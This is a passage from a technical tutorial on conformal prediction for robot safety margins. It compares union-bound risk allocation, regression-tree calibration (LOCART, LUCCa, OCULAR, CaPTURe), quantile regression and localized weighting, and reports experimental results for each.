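This is the union bound, or Boole's inequality. If the engineer wants 95% of runs to stay within the bounds throughout, the levels α_k must add up to at most 5%. The table shows three ways to divide the 5% for the delivery robot when every run visits all three regions and data are plentiful.

| Permitted miscoverage (far, middle, near) | Far bound | Middle bound | Near bound |
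|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67%, 1.67%, 1.67% | 8.6 cm | 14.8 cm | 33.4 cm |
| 0.5%, 0.5%, 4% | 9.1 cm | 16.0 cm | 30.8 cm |
| 4%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 8.2 cm | 16.0 cm | 36.6 cm |
| One bound for the whole run, 5% | 30.2 cm | 30.2 cm | 30.2 cm |

With equal shares, the near bound is 3 cm larger than the whole-run bound, while the far bound is more than 20 cm smaller.

Rarely visited regions use up little of the total. If 3% of runs visit the near region and the bound there fails in at most 5% of those visits, the region contributes at most 0.15 percentage points to the 5%. The engineer can give the rest to the other regions, but needs a cautious estimate of the visit rate. (With 30 visits in 1,000 independent runs, the rate is below about 4.1% with 95% confidence.)

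How conservative the union bound is depends on whether the same runs fail in several regions. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) works out the two extremes. If no run fails in more than one region, the bound is exact. If the same runs fail in all K regions and each region has an equal share of the permitted failure rate, the true rate is 1/K of the permitted one. A 5% limit split equally among three regions would then give a true rate of 1.67%, compared with 4.9% if failures were independent. A dirty lens that spoils a whole run makes the bound more conservative because it causes failures in several regions of the same run.

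Equal shares can also allocate risk where it isn't needed. In *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020), a planner had to keep a vehicle within boundaries with a failure probability of at most 3%. The true failure probability was far below this limit when the planner divided the 3% equally, but very close to it when the planner repeatedly adjusted the shares.

The union bound becomes expensive with many parts. Dividing 5% among the 1,000 time steps of a run leaves 0.005% for each step, which takes at least 19,999 calibration runs. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, avoid it by giving each run a single score,

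max(w₁·E₁, …, w_T·E_T),

where E_t is the error at step t and w_t is a weight. If C is the calibrated quantile of this score, the bound at step t is C/w_t. They choose the weights on one set of runs, to make C as small as possible, and calibrate C on another. The same idea works with regions in place of time steps, and Geng and colleagues suggest it as future work. It would help most when the same runs fail in several regions. But its guarantee is an average over all runs, so it promises nothing about the few that go near an obstacle.

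### Searching for regions and levels

Geng and colleagues use regional bounds to prove before deployment that a robot is safe. They use reachability analysis, which computes, for each time step, a set containing every state the robot could be in, given its starting states and a limit on its errors. Smaller error bounds give smaller sets, and if the sets stay clear of the wall, so does the robot. Because the sets contain the true state, the analysis can use bounds indexed by true state, which a filter on a moving robot cannot do.

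They let a genetic algorithm choose both the regions and the levels α_k. Each candidate solution is a list of straight cuts through the state space together with a level for each region. The algorithm starts with 1,000 random candidates, keeps the better half, and fills the other half with combinations of surviving candidates, some of them randomly altered. After 100 rounds it returns the best candidate, meaning the one with the smallest loss

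L = Σ_k n_k · q_k · Σ γ^t,

where n_k is the number of recorded steps in region k, the inner sum runs over those steps, t is the time of each step within its run, and γ is 0.9 or slightly more. Early steps count more because errors grow as the analysis carries them forward. The search uses its own set of runs, and the final bounds come from fresh ones.

One of their two test cases is Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a weak car must swing back and forth in a valley to climb a hill. A neural network estimates the car's position from blurred images. They simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps and used 500 for the search, 1,500 for calibration and 2,000 for testing. The target is 95%, so if the allowed 5% failure rate is split equally among seven regions, each region's bound may fail in 0.71% of runs. If all 1,500 calibration runs cross a region, its bound is the tenth-largest score. The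 other test case is the small racing car with LiDAR, with 1,000 runs for the search, 1,000 for calibration and 2,000 for testing. In both cases, they compared their bounds with the time-based bounds of Cleaveland and colleagues at the same 95% target.

| | Regional bounds | Time-based bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: total width of the sets | 4.360 | 5.508 |
| Mountain Car: test coverage | 95.2% | 94.2% |
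| Mountain Car: computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours |
| Racing car: total area of the sets | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Racing car: smallest proven distance to a wall | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Racing car: test coverage | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Racing car: computing time | 213 hours | 196 hours |

The table gives the setting with the smallest sets for each method. In Mountain Car, regional bounds reduced the total width by about a fifth. The difference in coverage there may be due to chance, since the standard error with 2,000 test runs is about half a percentage point. The analysis took five times as long because a set that straddles a border between regions has to be split and each part followed separately. With only two regions, the total width was 9.845, much larger than with time-based bounds. Regional bounds beat every time-based setting only with four or more regions.

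For the racing car, the sets were hardly smaller, but the proven distance to the wall was about a centimetre larger. Only 2.5% of test runs exceeded the regional bounds, while the target allows 5%. Geng and colleagues attribute this low rate to the union bound. Regions that only some runs visit may also contribute, because they account for less than their share of the allowed 5%.

Where the borders between regions are placed appears to matter a good deal. In the earlier Mountain Car experiments of Waite and colleagues, the widest set over the 90 steps measured 0.203 with seven regions of equal size and 0.115 with seven regions that the genetic algorithm chose. With time-based bounds, it measured 0.225.

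Some boxes between the cuts contain no recorded states, and Geng and colleagues merge each of them with the neighbouring region that has the smallest bound. This is risky near a safety boundary because states that the robot has never visited get the least cautious bound available. A safety filter should use the largest neighbouring bound instead.

### Where the permitted misses fall

Geng and colleagues want the search to use lower confidence in high-error regions, because lowering it there shrinks the bounds most. This does not weaken the guarantee for the whole run. At most 5% of runs exceed the bounds anywhere, and the analysis covers the rest.

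Path planners have long used the same reasoning. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* describes a racing driver who may hit the wall with a probability of at most 0.1%. A good driver keeps a wide margin on the straight, where going closer to the wall gains nothing, and takes the risk at the corner, where it shortens the path. In that example, hitting the wall is equally bad everywhere, but a perception model's miss matters more beside a wall. If the engineer moves permitted misses from the straight to the corner, more of them will end in collisions, even though the 5% limit still holds.

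If the small racing car's error bounds used lower confidence in high-error regions, the permitted misses would occur near the corner, right before the car comes closest to the wall.

Whether the search does this depends on how often the robot visits each region. The loss weights each region by its visit count n_k, and the inner sum also has n_k terms, so without the time factor a region's weight grows with the square of its visits. For the delivery robot, a centimetre of bound in the far region would count about 2,000 times as much as a centimetre in the near region. The search would give almost the whole 5% to the far region, which happens to be safe. At a racing corner that every run passes through, the high-error region has many steps and could well receive a large share.

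Choosing the levels freely instead of setting them equal, with the same number of cuts, reduced the total size of the sets by only 3.5% at most in Mountain Car and 0.5% to 2% for the racing car. An engineer can therefore fix a strict level for the regions near obstacles and use the search to divide only the remainder. For the delivery robot, the strict level in the third row of the earlier table adds about 6 cm to the near margin compared with the second row, and it reduces the permitted share of runs with a near miss from 4% to 0.5%. The strict level also requires at least 199 calibration runs that visit the near region.

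### The leader-follower theorem

Suganda and Hu state a guarantee for whole runs that is stronger than the union bound allows. According to their theorem, among runs that visit a given set of regions, the probability of keeping the leader in view throughout is at least 1 minus the sum of those regions' levels. With their levels of 1% (near), 10% (middle) and 45% (far), a run that visits only the near and middle regions would keep the leader in view throughout with probability at least 89%.

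The calibration does not support this, because the middle bound comes from all runs that visit the middle region, whatever else they visit. It therefore limits only the average miscoverage over those runs, but the proof applies the same limit to runs with one particular V. Suppose 90% of runs visit all three regions, and the other 10% start near the edge of the camera's view and visit only the near and middle ones. The middle bound can fail in 10% of the runs that visit its region and still meet its target, and these could be exactly the runs that start near the edge. It would then fail in every run to which the theorem's 89% guarantee applies.

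Their claim about single moments has the same problem. They state that the bound holds with probability 1 − α_k at any time t, given that the follower is in region k at that time. But the runs in region k at a particular time, such as the start, are only some of the runs that visit it, and they may be the difficult ones.

Calibrating separately for each possible V would make the theorem hold, but with three regions V has seven possible values, and each would need its own calibration runs. The filter also cannot use V to choose a bound, because V is unknown until the run ends.

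The theorem also contains a weaker claim about all runs together, which does follow from the union bound, provided the filter always finds a permitted action. This claim gives 1 − (0.01 + 0.10 + 0.45) = 44%. In the experiment, the leader's route took the follower through all three regions, so V should have varied little, and the error in the proof probably made no practical difference.

The follower succeeded in 95 of 100 trials, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 89% to 98%. This is consistent with the 44% guarantee, which is only a lower limit. The guarantee allows a failure rate of up to 56%, and 45 of those percentage points come from the far region, where a miss rarely matters. If the engineer could show that a miss there never causes the follower to lose the leader, the guarantee would rise to 89%.

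To guarantee 95% without such an argument, the three levels must add up to 5%, for example 1% near, 1% in the middle and 3% far. The far bound would then have to hold in 97% of runs instead of 55%, and the margin would grow in the calm states, where an overly wide margin had often blocked the filter.

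## Learning the regions from the errors

Engineers do not always know in advance where a model's errors are large. For example, the slippery patches on a floor may be unmapped, or a network's distance estimates may be poor only when the robot turns past a glass door. A regression tree can find such places from recorded errors, and it is a simpler tool for this than a genetic search. *Regression Trees for Fast and Adaptive Prediction Intervals* (Cabezas, Otto and colleagues, 2024) presents a version called LOCART, which has four steps when applied to a robot.

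1. Compute the error score of every calibration example.
2. Divide the examples at random into two parts. If they come from runs, keep each run whole.
3. On the first part, fit a regression tree that predicts the error score from the state and the command.
4. Sort the second part into the tree's leaves and compute the usual quantile in each leaf.

The algorithm grows the tree by splitting the examples in two. It tests every input variable and threshold, such as "speed above 0.9 m/s", and keeps the split that most reduces the variance of the error scores within the two groups. It then splits each group the same way, until the groups are too small or further splits no longer help. The final groups are the leaves, and each leaf is a box in the space of states and commands.

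The leaves do not depend on the second part of the data, so step 4 is ordinary calibration by region. Coverage is at least 1−α in each leaf, and a 95% bound still needs 19 examples per leaf.

Cabezas and colleagues show that the ideal regions group states whose errors have the same distribution, even if those states are far apart. For example, two glass doors at opposite ends of a building can share a leaf. When all states in a leaf have the same error distribution, the coverage in the leaf is also the coverage at each state. They prove that LOCART approaches this state-by-state coverage as the data grow, provided the leaves keep enough examples and become uniform enough.

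Each dataset in their simulations had 20 input variables. When the spread of the output depended on only one of them, coverage at a state differed from the 90% target by an average of 0.029 with LOCART and 0.066 with a single bound. When the spread depended on the average of five variables, the gaps were 0.064 and 0.066, so the tree barely helped. Each split uses only one variable, so a tree needs many splits to follow a diagonal border.

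The border of the near-boundary states is often of this kind, because a barrier value such as the car's d − v²/10 combines distance and speed. The engineer should therefore give the tree the barrier value as an extra input. Cabezas and colleagues similarly added an estimate of the output's variance, which reduced the gap for five variables to 0.052.

### Why the tree needs its own data

Fitting the tree and computing the quantiles on the same examples breaks the rule that regions must not depend on the calibration scores. This can reduce coverage more than moving a single border does, because fitting a tree means choosing among many possible regions. Suppose the errors have the same distribution in every state, and a search compares ten separate regions with 19 calibration examples each, then keeps the one with the smallest maximum error. That maximum is the region's 95% bound, but on average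 it covers only 86% of new errors there. With 100 regions, coverage falls to 76%. If the engineer instead computes the chosen region's bound from 19 fresh examples, average coverage is 95%, even though the choice of region is just as arbitrary.

Cabezas and colleagues nevertheless suggest that engineers can skip the division in practice, since only the theory requires it, and they report good results without it. Their trees did not split groups smaller than about 100 examples, which limits the harm from skipping it. For a safety margin, the division still seems worthwhile because the most important leaves are often the smallest.

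There are two ways to avoid dividing the calibration data. *Adaptive Uncertainty Quantification for Generative AI* uses a tree that splits only at fixed places, such as the middle of a variable's range, so adding one example rarely changes the leaves. Coverage in each leaf is then only slightly below the target.

The other way is to take the regions from the model itself. *LoBoost* (Santos, Coscrato and colleagues, 2026) does this for gradient-boosted models, which add up many small trees that each correct the ones before. Two states belong to the same region if they fall into the same leaf in each of the first k trees. Training has already fixed these leaves, so all the calibration data can be used to estimate the quantiles. Worst-slab coverage was higher than with a single bound on all eleven benchmark datasets. But these leaves group states with similar predictions, and the errors in those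 predictions can be very different.

### A scale for each leaf

Marques and Berenson applied LOCART to models of motion, in a method they call LUCCa. Their model predicts a normal distribution for the next state, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, instead of a single point. If the robot actually ends up in state y, the error score is the Mahalanobis distance

√((y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)),

which measures the error relative to the spread that the model predicted. An error of 10 cm gives a high score where the predicted spread is 2 cm and a low one where it is 20 cm.

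For a correct model with four state variables, 90% of the squared distances would be below 7.78, a value from the chi-squared distribution. If the 90% bound in a leaf is q, Marques and Berenson multiply the covariance there by

ξ = q²/7.78.

The ellipsoid that holds 90% of this wider normal distribution contains the true next state with probability at least 90%, on average over the leaf. For example, if q is 5, ξ is 3.2 and the ellipsoid becomes about 1.8 times as wide in every direction.

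They tested LUCCa on a double integrator, a simulated point that moves in a plane under commanded accelerations. The point had to cross four maps with normal and slippery ground. The tree's inputs were position, velocity and command, so it could separate the slippery areas by their location. At each step, a planner compared 4,096 possible sequences of eight commands and heavily penalised those whose ellipsoids touched an obstacle.

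In 30 runs per map, the robot collided in 0% to 3% of runs with LUCCa and in 30% to 83% without it. Zero collisions in 30 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 12%. The robot was also slower with LUCCa on three of the four maps, partly because the planner avoided states with large ellipsoids. On one of those maps, it took 505 steps on average with LUCCa, compared with 367 in the successful runs without it.

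The comparison method used the model's own covariance without calibration. The experiment therefore shows that calibration prevents collisions here, but not that calibrating each leaf separately is better than calibrating one scale for the whole map.

### Taking the regions to a new map

A tree that splits by position works only on the map where the engineer collected the data. Marques and Berenson remove this limit in OCULAR, which replaces the robot's position with what its camera sees:

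1. A depth image and an image with a label for each pixel, such as ice or obstacle, give a flat map of the ground ahead.
2. A neural network compresses this map into six numbers.
3. The tree splits on these six numbers, the velocity and the command.

The calibration data came from three maps and the tests from a fourth. This time the experiments included a single calibrated scale and a tree that used velocity and command but no images. The table gives the range over four maps, with a coverage target of 90% and 30 planning runs per map.

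| Method | Coverage on normal ground | Coverage on slippery ground | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 90% | 6% | 0–33% |
| One scale for the whole map | 100% | 62–72% | 0% |
| LUCCa, with data from the test map | 91% | 93–94% | 100% |
| Tree without position or images | 100% | 89–91% | 100% |
| OCULAR, with data from other maps | 91% | 91–94% | 100% |

With the single scale, the ellipsoids were so large that every plan touched an obstacle. The penalty could no longer separate good plans from bad ones, so the robot simply headed for the goal.

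The tree without images had even larger ellipsoids on normal ground, yet all its runs succeeded. Its bounds depended on speed and command, so the planner could probably shrink them by slowing down. On these maps, images made the bounds tighter and most routes a little faster, but the planner drove safely without them. Images mattered more in a second simulation, which used three layouts of a snowy road junction. Without images, coverage on ice was 76% to 82%, and in one layout every run failed. OCULAR's coverage on ice was 90% to 91%, and all its runs succeeded.

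OCULAR's guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Steps on the new map must be exchangeable with steps on the old ones, ground that looks the same must be equally slippery everywhere, and the planner must have a correct map of the obstacles it has seen. The calibration sets contained 176,000 to 242,000 steps, but these came from only three maps. Three maps are a very small sample if maps differ in a way the camera does not show, such as ice that is wetter in one place.

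Marques and Berenson also warn that poor settings for the tree or the image network can lead to coverage below the target. The guarantee still holds for each leaf, but a leaf that mixes ice with dry road can have most of its misses on the ice.

### Regions that include the next contact

In the marble maze, the size of the error depended on what the marble would touch after the move. CaPTURe, the method in *Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces*, therefore adds this next contact to the tree's inputs. The model predicts several possible next positions (16 for the marble), and the error score is the distance from the true position to the eighth nearest of them.

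The robot has to choose an action before it knows the next contact, so CaPTURe considers every possible contact, as a filter does when it does not know the true region. For each contact, it keeps the positions with that contact that are within the leaf's bound. The final set is the union of these positions and excludes any inside walls.

The table compares the methods on the marble maze and inserting a peg into a tight hole, again with a target of 90%. Marble success is the average over six maze sections with 30 runs each, and peg success is out of 50 attempts.

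| Method | Marble: free space | Marble: wall, corner | Marble: success | Peg: free space | Peg: point, edge contact | Peg: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | – | – | 73% | – | – | 14% |
| One bound | 76% | 96%, 99% | 71% | 83% | 97%, 93% | 48% |
| LUCCa | 83% | 94%, 97% | 52% | 84% | 97%, 94% | 48% |
| Tree without next contact | 84% | 93%, 95% | 76% | 85% | 97%, 95% | 48% |
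| CaPTURe | 90% | 90%, 91% | 91% | 91% | 90%, 90% | 78% |

A tree that splits only on the current state and command removes about half of the shortfall in free space for the marble, but very little for the peg. The rest disappears only when the tree can also split on the next contact.

Correct coverage did not ensure success. One version of CaPTURe, which scores the distance to the single nearest predicted position, had at least 90% coverage in every contact category for the peg but inserted the peg in only 20% of attempts. Its regions were more irregular and harder to plan with. On the marble maze, LUCCa did worse than no calibration. Its ellipsoids extend through walls and cover pits that the marble could not reach in one step, so in the central section the marble never arrived within the time limit.

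CaPTURe requires an exact map of all walls and contacts. It also assumes that the robot knows its current state, but the delivery robot does not, because its distances are estimates.

### One step ahead, and enough data in every leaf

All three methods guarantee coverage only for the next step. After that, the planner has to start from a predicted state, whose errors are not exchangeable with those in the calibration set. Marques and Berenson prove coverage at later steps, but their proof requires a linear model, a controller that cancels the previous error exactly at each step, and at least as many independent commands as state variables. It also applies only when a single scale is used for all states. Their test robot has four state variables and two commands, so the proof does not apply to it.

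In practice, LUCCa multiplies the covariance by ξ again at each planned step. Coverage stayed above 90% over the whole horizon in all four test cases, but the ellipsoids grow quickly. With ξ = 2, eight steps multiply the initial covariance by 256, in addition to its normal growth. Over longer horizons, every plan can appear unsafe.

The number of calibration examples per leaf depends on how the engineer divides the data. In the first LUCCa experiments, 80% of the data went to fitting the tree, which could split any group of 40 or more. If it split a group of 40 into two leaves of 20, each leaf would receive about five calibration examples, but a 90% bound needs at least nine. The engineer can check for such leaves before the robot moves and merge them with a neighbour, as long as the choice of which leaves to merge depends only on the number of examples, not their scores.

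OCULAR used 70% of the data to fit the tree and required at least 300 of those examples per leaf, so the smallest leaves have about 129 examples for calibration. Even so, about one in twenty leaves of that size will have coverage below 85%. The calibration sets for a single map had at least 71,000 steps, or about an hour of driving at 20 steps per second.

The simulated data also differed from a robot's log. Marques and Berenson generated their examples from an even grid of positions, velocities and commands, so fast states close to a wall were as common as any others. Such states are rare in ordinary driving, so a tree trained on a robot's log may not separate them into their own region.

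### Large errors are not the same as danger

A tree splits where it can reduce the variance of the errors most, which depends on how many examples a split affects. Suppose the delivery robot spends 40% of its time in a dim corridor, where its errors have a standard deviation of 4 cm instead of 2 cm. Only 0.5% of its steps are near the safety boundary, where its errors have a standard deviation of 10 cm. Splitting off the corridor reduces the variance nearly four times as much as splitting off the states near the boundary, so the tree splits off the corridor first, although most misses there are harmless.

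Later splits may not correct this. If the tree has 10,000 steps, about 30 of them are near the boundary and outside the corridor. With a minimum of 300 steps per leaf, the best leaf for those 30 also contains 270 calm steps. Its 95% bound is about 6.8 cm, which fails for half of the 30. A smaller minimum would let the tree isolate the 30 steps, but their leaf might then have too few calibration examples for a finite bound.

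The tree can also miss differences that matter for the bound, because it compares average errors and the bound depends on the largest ones. Suppose the error is always 4 cm in one kind of state, and in another kind it is 2 cm nine times out of ten and 22 cm otherwise. Both kinds average 4 cm, so separating them does not reduce the variance. If they are equally common, a 95% bound for the leaf they share can be as low as 4 cm, which fails in a tenth of the states of the second kind.

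If near and calm states have the same distribution of errors, putting them in the same leaf does no harm, but it still prevents the engineer from requiring 99% coverage near the boundary and 90% elsewhere.

### Forcing the first split

The engineer can fix this by making the first split by hand. Before looking at any scores, the engineer chooses a limit for the barrier value, say 25 cm, and grows a separate tree on each side of it. If the filter has only an estimate of the barrier value, the split must use that estimate, as in any calibration by region. No leaf can then contain both near and calm states. Coverage in the near region is an average of the coverage in its leaves, so it is at least 95% if each leaf reaches 95%. Each side can also have its own α and minimum leaf size.

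In the example, the two parts of the data might contain 50 near steps each. That is too few for a useful tree, so the engineer should not split the near region. Because its border does not depend on the errors, the engineer can use all 100 near steps for calibration. That is enough for a 95% bound and barely enough for a finite 99% bound. Outside the near region, the engineer can still use the tree to find the dim corridor.

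The engineer could also weight each step by exp(−h/h₀) when fitting the tree, as in the audit, or have the tree predict only overestimates of the distance. Both changes preserve the guarantee and direct the splits towards dangerous errors, but only the forced split ensures that states near the boundary never share a bound with calm ones.

A learned tree can have more than a hundred leaves, and the margin may jump at every border between them. Adding a buffer at the forced split is easy, but adding one at every other border is impractical. Cabezas and colleagues smooth the jumps by averaging the bounds from 100 trees, each fitted to a different random resample of the data. In the simulation with one relevant variable, this reduced the average coverage gap from 0.029 to 0.017. However, the averaged bound no longer has a finite-sample guarantee, either in each leaf or overall.

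## Bounds that vary continuously with the state

A tree gives all states in a leaf the same bound, so the margin jumps at every border. Four other methods compute a bound q(x) that can differ between states. The impossibility theorem applies to all four, and they fail in different ways in rare states.

### Dividing the error by a predicted spread

The engineer trains a second model to predict σ̂(x), the typical size of the error in state x. The error score is then E/σ̂(x), and ordinary split conformal prediction gives its quantile q. The bound is

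q(x) = q · σ̂(x).

The Mahalanobis distance that LUCCa uses applies the same idea in several dimensions.

If σ̂ equals the true standard deviation in all three of the delivery robot's regions, q is 1.96 and the bounds are 3.9, 7.8 and 19.6 cm, the same as with separate calibration. If σ̂ is 5 cm in near states instead of 10 cm, the scores there double, but they make up only 2% of all scores, so q rises only to 2.01. The near bound is then about 10 cm and fails in about 32% of near steps, which is better than the pooled bound's 64% but far above the 5% target.

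The guarantee is marginal for any σ̂ that the engineer fixes before calibration. *Conformal prediction with local weights* (Hore and Barber, 2023) points out that no choice of score gives split conformal prediction even an approximate local guarantee for all distributions. Only the relative sizes of the predicted spreads matter. If σ̂ is half the right size everywhere, q doubles and the bounds are correct. But a spread model is likely to be worst in near states, because its training data contain few of them.

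A simple fix is to calibrate the scaled scores separately in the near region, which restores region coverage. In the example, q would be 3.92 there, so the margin would again be 3.92 × 5 cm = 19.6 cm. σ̂ then only determines how the margin varies within the region.

A predicted spread can also be far too large. Guan (2021), in *Localized Conformal Prediction*, compared several scores on two Facebook datasets with a 95% target. The average interval length was 1.12 and 1.05 with unscaled scores, but over 100 on both with scaled scores. On examples where every method gave a finite interval, the intervals from scaled scores averaged only 0.95 and 0.87, so a few inputs with enormous predicted spreads must have caused the difference. A robot that reached such a state would have no permitted action. The engineer can cap the predicted spread σ̂ before calibration without losing the guarantee.

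### Predicting the quantiles

The second model can instead predict a quantile of the error. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, almost any model can learn to do this if the engineer replaces its loss function with the pinball loss. For the 95% quantile, this loss is 0.95 times the gap between the prediction and the actual error when the prediction is too low, and 0.05 times the gap when it is too high. The best prediction is the value that the error exceeds 5% of the time.

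Romano, Patterson and Candès added a calibration step in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019). Write e for the signed error, and l(x) and u(x) for its predicted quantiles at levels α/2 and 1−α/2. The score is

max(l(x) − e, e − u(x)),

which is positive if e lies outside the predicted interval and negative if it lies inside. If c is the calibrated quantile of these scores, the final interval runs from l(x) − c to u(x) + c. A filter that only needs protection from overestimates can use a single quantile at level 1−α, with the score e − u(x) and the margin u(x) + c.

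Good quantile predictions help a lot. In a simulation with one input, Braun and colleagues estimated an average coverage gap of 0.076 for a bound of constant width and 0.015 for conformalized quantile regression. But the guarantee is still marginal, and c is a single number for all states.

Suppose the delivery robot's network predicts the 95% quantile of the absolute error correctly in far and middle states, but predicts 9.8 cm instead of 19.6 cm in near ones. The correction c is then about one millimetre, and the bound still fails in 32% of near steps. *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (2022) notes that c can be negative, so calibration can also make a correct prediction too small. If the network is right in near and middle states but predicts 2 cm too much in far ones, c is about −1.9 cm. Miscoverage then rises from 5% to 13% in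 middle states and to nearly 8% in near ones.

Guan gives an example in which the quantiles are hard to learn. The standard deviation of the output falls to 0.16 towards the ends of the input range, then jumps to 2 in the outermost tenth of the inputs. A neural network trained on 2,000 examples did not capture the jump well, and a single correction could not make up for the poor fit.

#### A test in robot control

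In *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use quantile predictions in a controller that plans several steps ahead. They bound the error in the filter's condition on the next barrier value. During the run, they lower α after each miss and raise it after each hit.

In simulation, a mobile robot and a quadrotor had to pass an obstacle, with 100 runs for each of three types of noise. Without a bound, the mobile robot never succeeded and the quadrotor succeeded in 40% to 45% of runs. With a bound, all runs succeeded, whether the bound used quantiles or the plain absolute error. The quantile bound was less conservative. The mobile robot's closest distance to the obstacle was 0.3% to 0.6% of the obstacle's radius, compared with 1.3% to 1.6% for the absolute-error bound.

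This provides little information about dangerous states, because the noise had the same distribution in every state. The margin also hardly depends on the state. Zhou and colleagues fit both quantiles to the absolute error, and the filter uses the lower one, which is close to zero everywhere, so nearly the whole margin comes from the single global correction. The margin is probably smaller largely because the correction covers errors in only one direction. Their guarantee is an average over time, so all the permitted misses could occur beside the obstacle.

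### Weighting calibration examples by closeness

Localized conformal prediction keeps the original error scores and gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the current state. A function H(xᵢ, x), called a kernel, measures the resemblance. One choice is exp(−d/b), where d is the distance between the two states and b is the bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weight falls off. A box kernel gives weight 1 within the bandwidth and 0 beyond it. The weights, scaled to add up to 1, are

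wᵢ = H(xᵢ, x) / (H(x₁, x) + … + H(xₙ, x) + H(x, x)).

The bound q(x) is the smallest value for which the scores at or below it have a total weight of at least 1−α. The current state also has a weight, and its unknown score counts as infinite.

With H(x, x) = 1, the unscaled weights of the calibration examples must add up to at least 19 for a finite 95% bound. With a box kernel, this means at least 19 examples within the bandwidth, the same minimum as for a region. Examples with unequal weights are about as informative as a smaller number of equally weighted ones, called the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ². In a d-dimensional state space, it shrinks roughly in proportion to b^d, where b is the bandwidth, so halving the bandwidth in four dimensions reduces it to about a sixteenth. Correlation within runs reduces it further.

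Guan ran a simulation with 1,000 calibration examples, one normally distributed input and noise that grows away from the centre. Narrower bandwidths produced more infinite intervals, with 29% at b = 0.04, 7% at b = 0.17 and 1% at b = 0.65. Infinite intervals occur where calibration examples are scarce, and Guan regards them as a warning whose value depends on the task. Guan chooses the bandwidth on the training data, minimising the length and variability of the intervals while limiting the share of infinite ones. The finite intervals then had an average length of 3.15, compared with 4.26 for a single bound.

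A wide bandwidth brings back the problem of pooling. Suppose a quarter of the weight around a near state falls on other near states and the rest on middle states. The 95% bound for this mixture is about 12.9 cm, and the model error exceeds it in about 20% of near steps.

#### Why the plain version can fail even on average

A weighted bound suits a random neighbour of the current state, which may be quite different from the current state. In an extreme case adapted from Guan, one central state has no error, and 200 outer states with large errors surround it. Each outer state is close to the centre but not to the other outer states. If the robot visits the centre 20 times as often as any single outer state, more than 95% of the weight around each outer state falls on scores of zero. The bound is then zero at every outer state and always fails there, so overall coverage is about 9%.

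Guan restores marginal coverage by adjusting the quantile's level. The method computes the weighted quantile around each calibration example and adjusts the level until at least 95% of the scores are within their own quantiles. But this adjustment counts all examples equally, so near states hardly influence it. Guan proves coverage at individual states only under smoothness assumptions and as the amount of data grows.

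#### What randomization adds

Hore and Barber centre the weights on a random point. At each step, the filter draws a point x̃ around the current state x, using the kernel as the probability density, and weights the calibration examples by their closeness to x̃ instead of x. Over all the occasions when the draw lands on a particular x̃, the robot's states have the same distribution as ordinary states reweighted by closeness to x̃. The method weights the calibration examples in the same way, so coverage is at least 1−α on average over those occasions.

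*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (Barber and Tibshirani, 2025) places this in a general framework in which each conformal method reveals part of the data and relies on a distribution for the rest.

The randomization leads to a guarantee for sets of states that nobody named in advance. With a box kernel of bandwidth b, coverage in any set B is at least

1 − α − P(X lies in B, within 2b of its border) / P(X lies in B).

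Suppose the kernel compares only barrier values, and the delivery robot's near states are spread evenly between 0 and 25 cm. With a bandwidth of 2 cm, 16% of near states lie within 4 cm of the region's border, so the guaranteed coverage is 79%. A bandwidth of 5 mm raises this to 91%, but it then takes about 475 near examples, or some 24,000 independent steps, to have an average of 19 within the bandwidth. Calibrating the near region separately guarantees 95% with 19 near examples, so it is a better choice than localization when the engineer already knows that the region is dangerous.

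Hore and Barber tested the methods with 2,000 calibration examples, a 90% target and up to 50 inputs, choosing the bandwidth so that the effective sample size was 50. They measured coverage separately in the inner and outer halves of the data. Except with very few inputs, the randomized method was about 1 percentage point off target and Guan's method was about 3 points off. Measuring coverage over half the data is a much easier test than measuring it in a region with 2% of the data.

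The drawback is that the margin changes at random. In the worst case, the interval's width varied by about 20% to 25% from its average. A near bound of 19.6 cm would then change by 4 or 5 cm from one time step to the next, even if the robot stood still, and the filter might brake suddenly. Reusing one random offset for a whole run would stop this, but the offset would then influence which states the robot reaches, and the proof requires a draw that depends only on the current state. Hore and Barber also tried averaging over many draws, but this guarantees only 1−2α coverage, and in practice the intervals were often much too wide.

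### Coverage under a class of reweightings

The fourth method fits the bound itself to the calibration scores. The engineer chooses d functions of the state, φ₁ to φ_d, and sets

q(x) = θ₁·φ₁(x) + … + θ_d·φ_d(x),

with the coefficients θ that minimise the pinball loss on the calibration scores. At the minimum, a small increase in θⱼ no longer reduces the loss. It would cost α·φⱼ for every hit and save (1−α)·φⱼ for every miss, so these amounts must balance. It follows that

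sum of φⱼ over the misses ≈ α · (sum of φⱼ over all examples).

The weighted miss rate is thus about α for each function and for any combination of them that is never negative. The rate is only approximate because the fitted bound passes exactly through up to d of the scores.

As before, a constant function gives marginal coverage, and an indicator that is 1 in the near region and 0 elsewhere gives coverage in that region. To put more weight on states closer to the boundary, the engineer can add the function exp(−h/h₀) from the audit, which grows as the barrier value h shrinks. Like the regions, these functions must use the estimated h if the filter does.

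Take the barrier values from the audit again, 10 cm in near states, 50 cm in middle ones and 2 m in far ones, with h₀ = 25 cm. With plenty of data, a constant and the exponential give

q = 3.9 cm + 25.3 cm · exp(−h/25 cm).

The bound is 3.9 cm in states far from the safety boundary, 7.3 cm in middle states and 20.9 cm in near states, with miss rates of 4.9%, 6.6% and 3.7% respectively. It uses only two coefficients, varies smoothly and is close to correct everywhere.

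If the engineer adds the near indicator, all three miss rates become 5%. The indicator's coefficient is −3.8 cm, so the margin drops by 3.8 cm when the robot enters the near region. Replacing the indicator with a ramp that rises from 0 at 45 cm to 1 at 25 cm would avoid the jump, but the guarantee would then apply to states weighted by the ramp.

#### One fit or a new fit at every step

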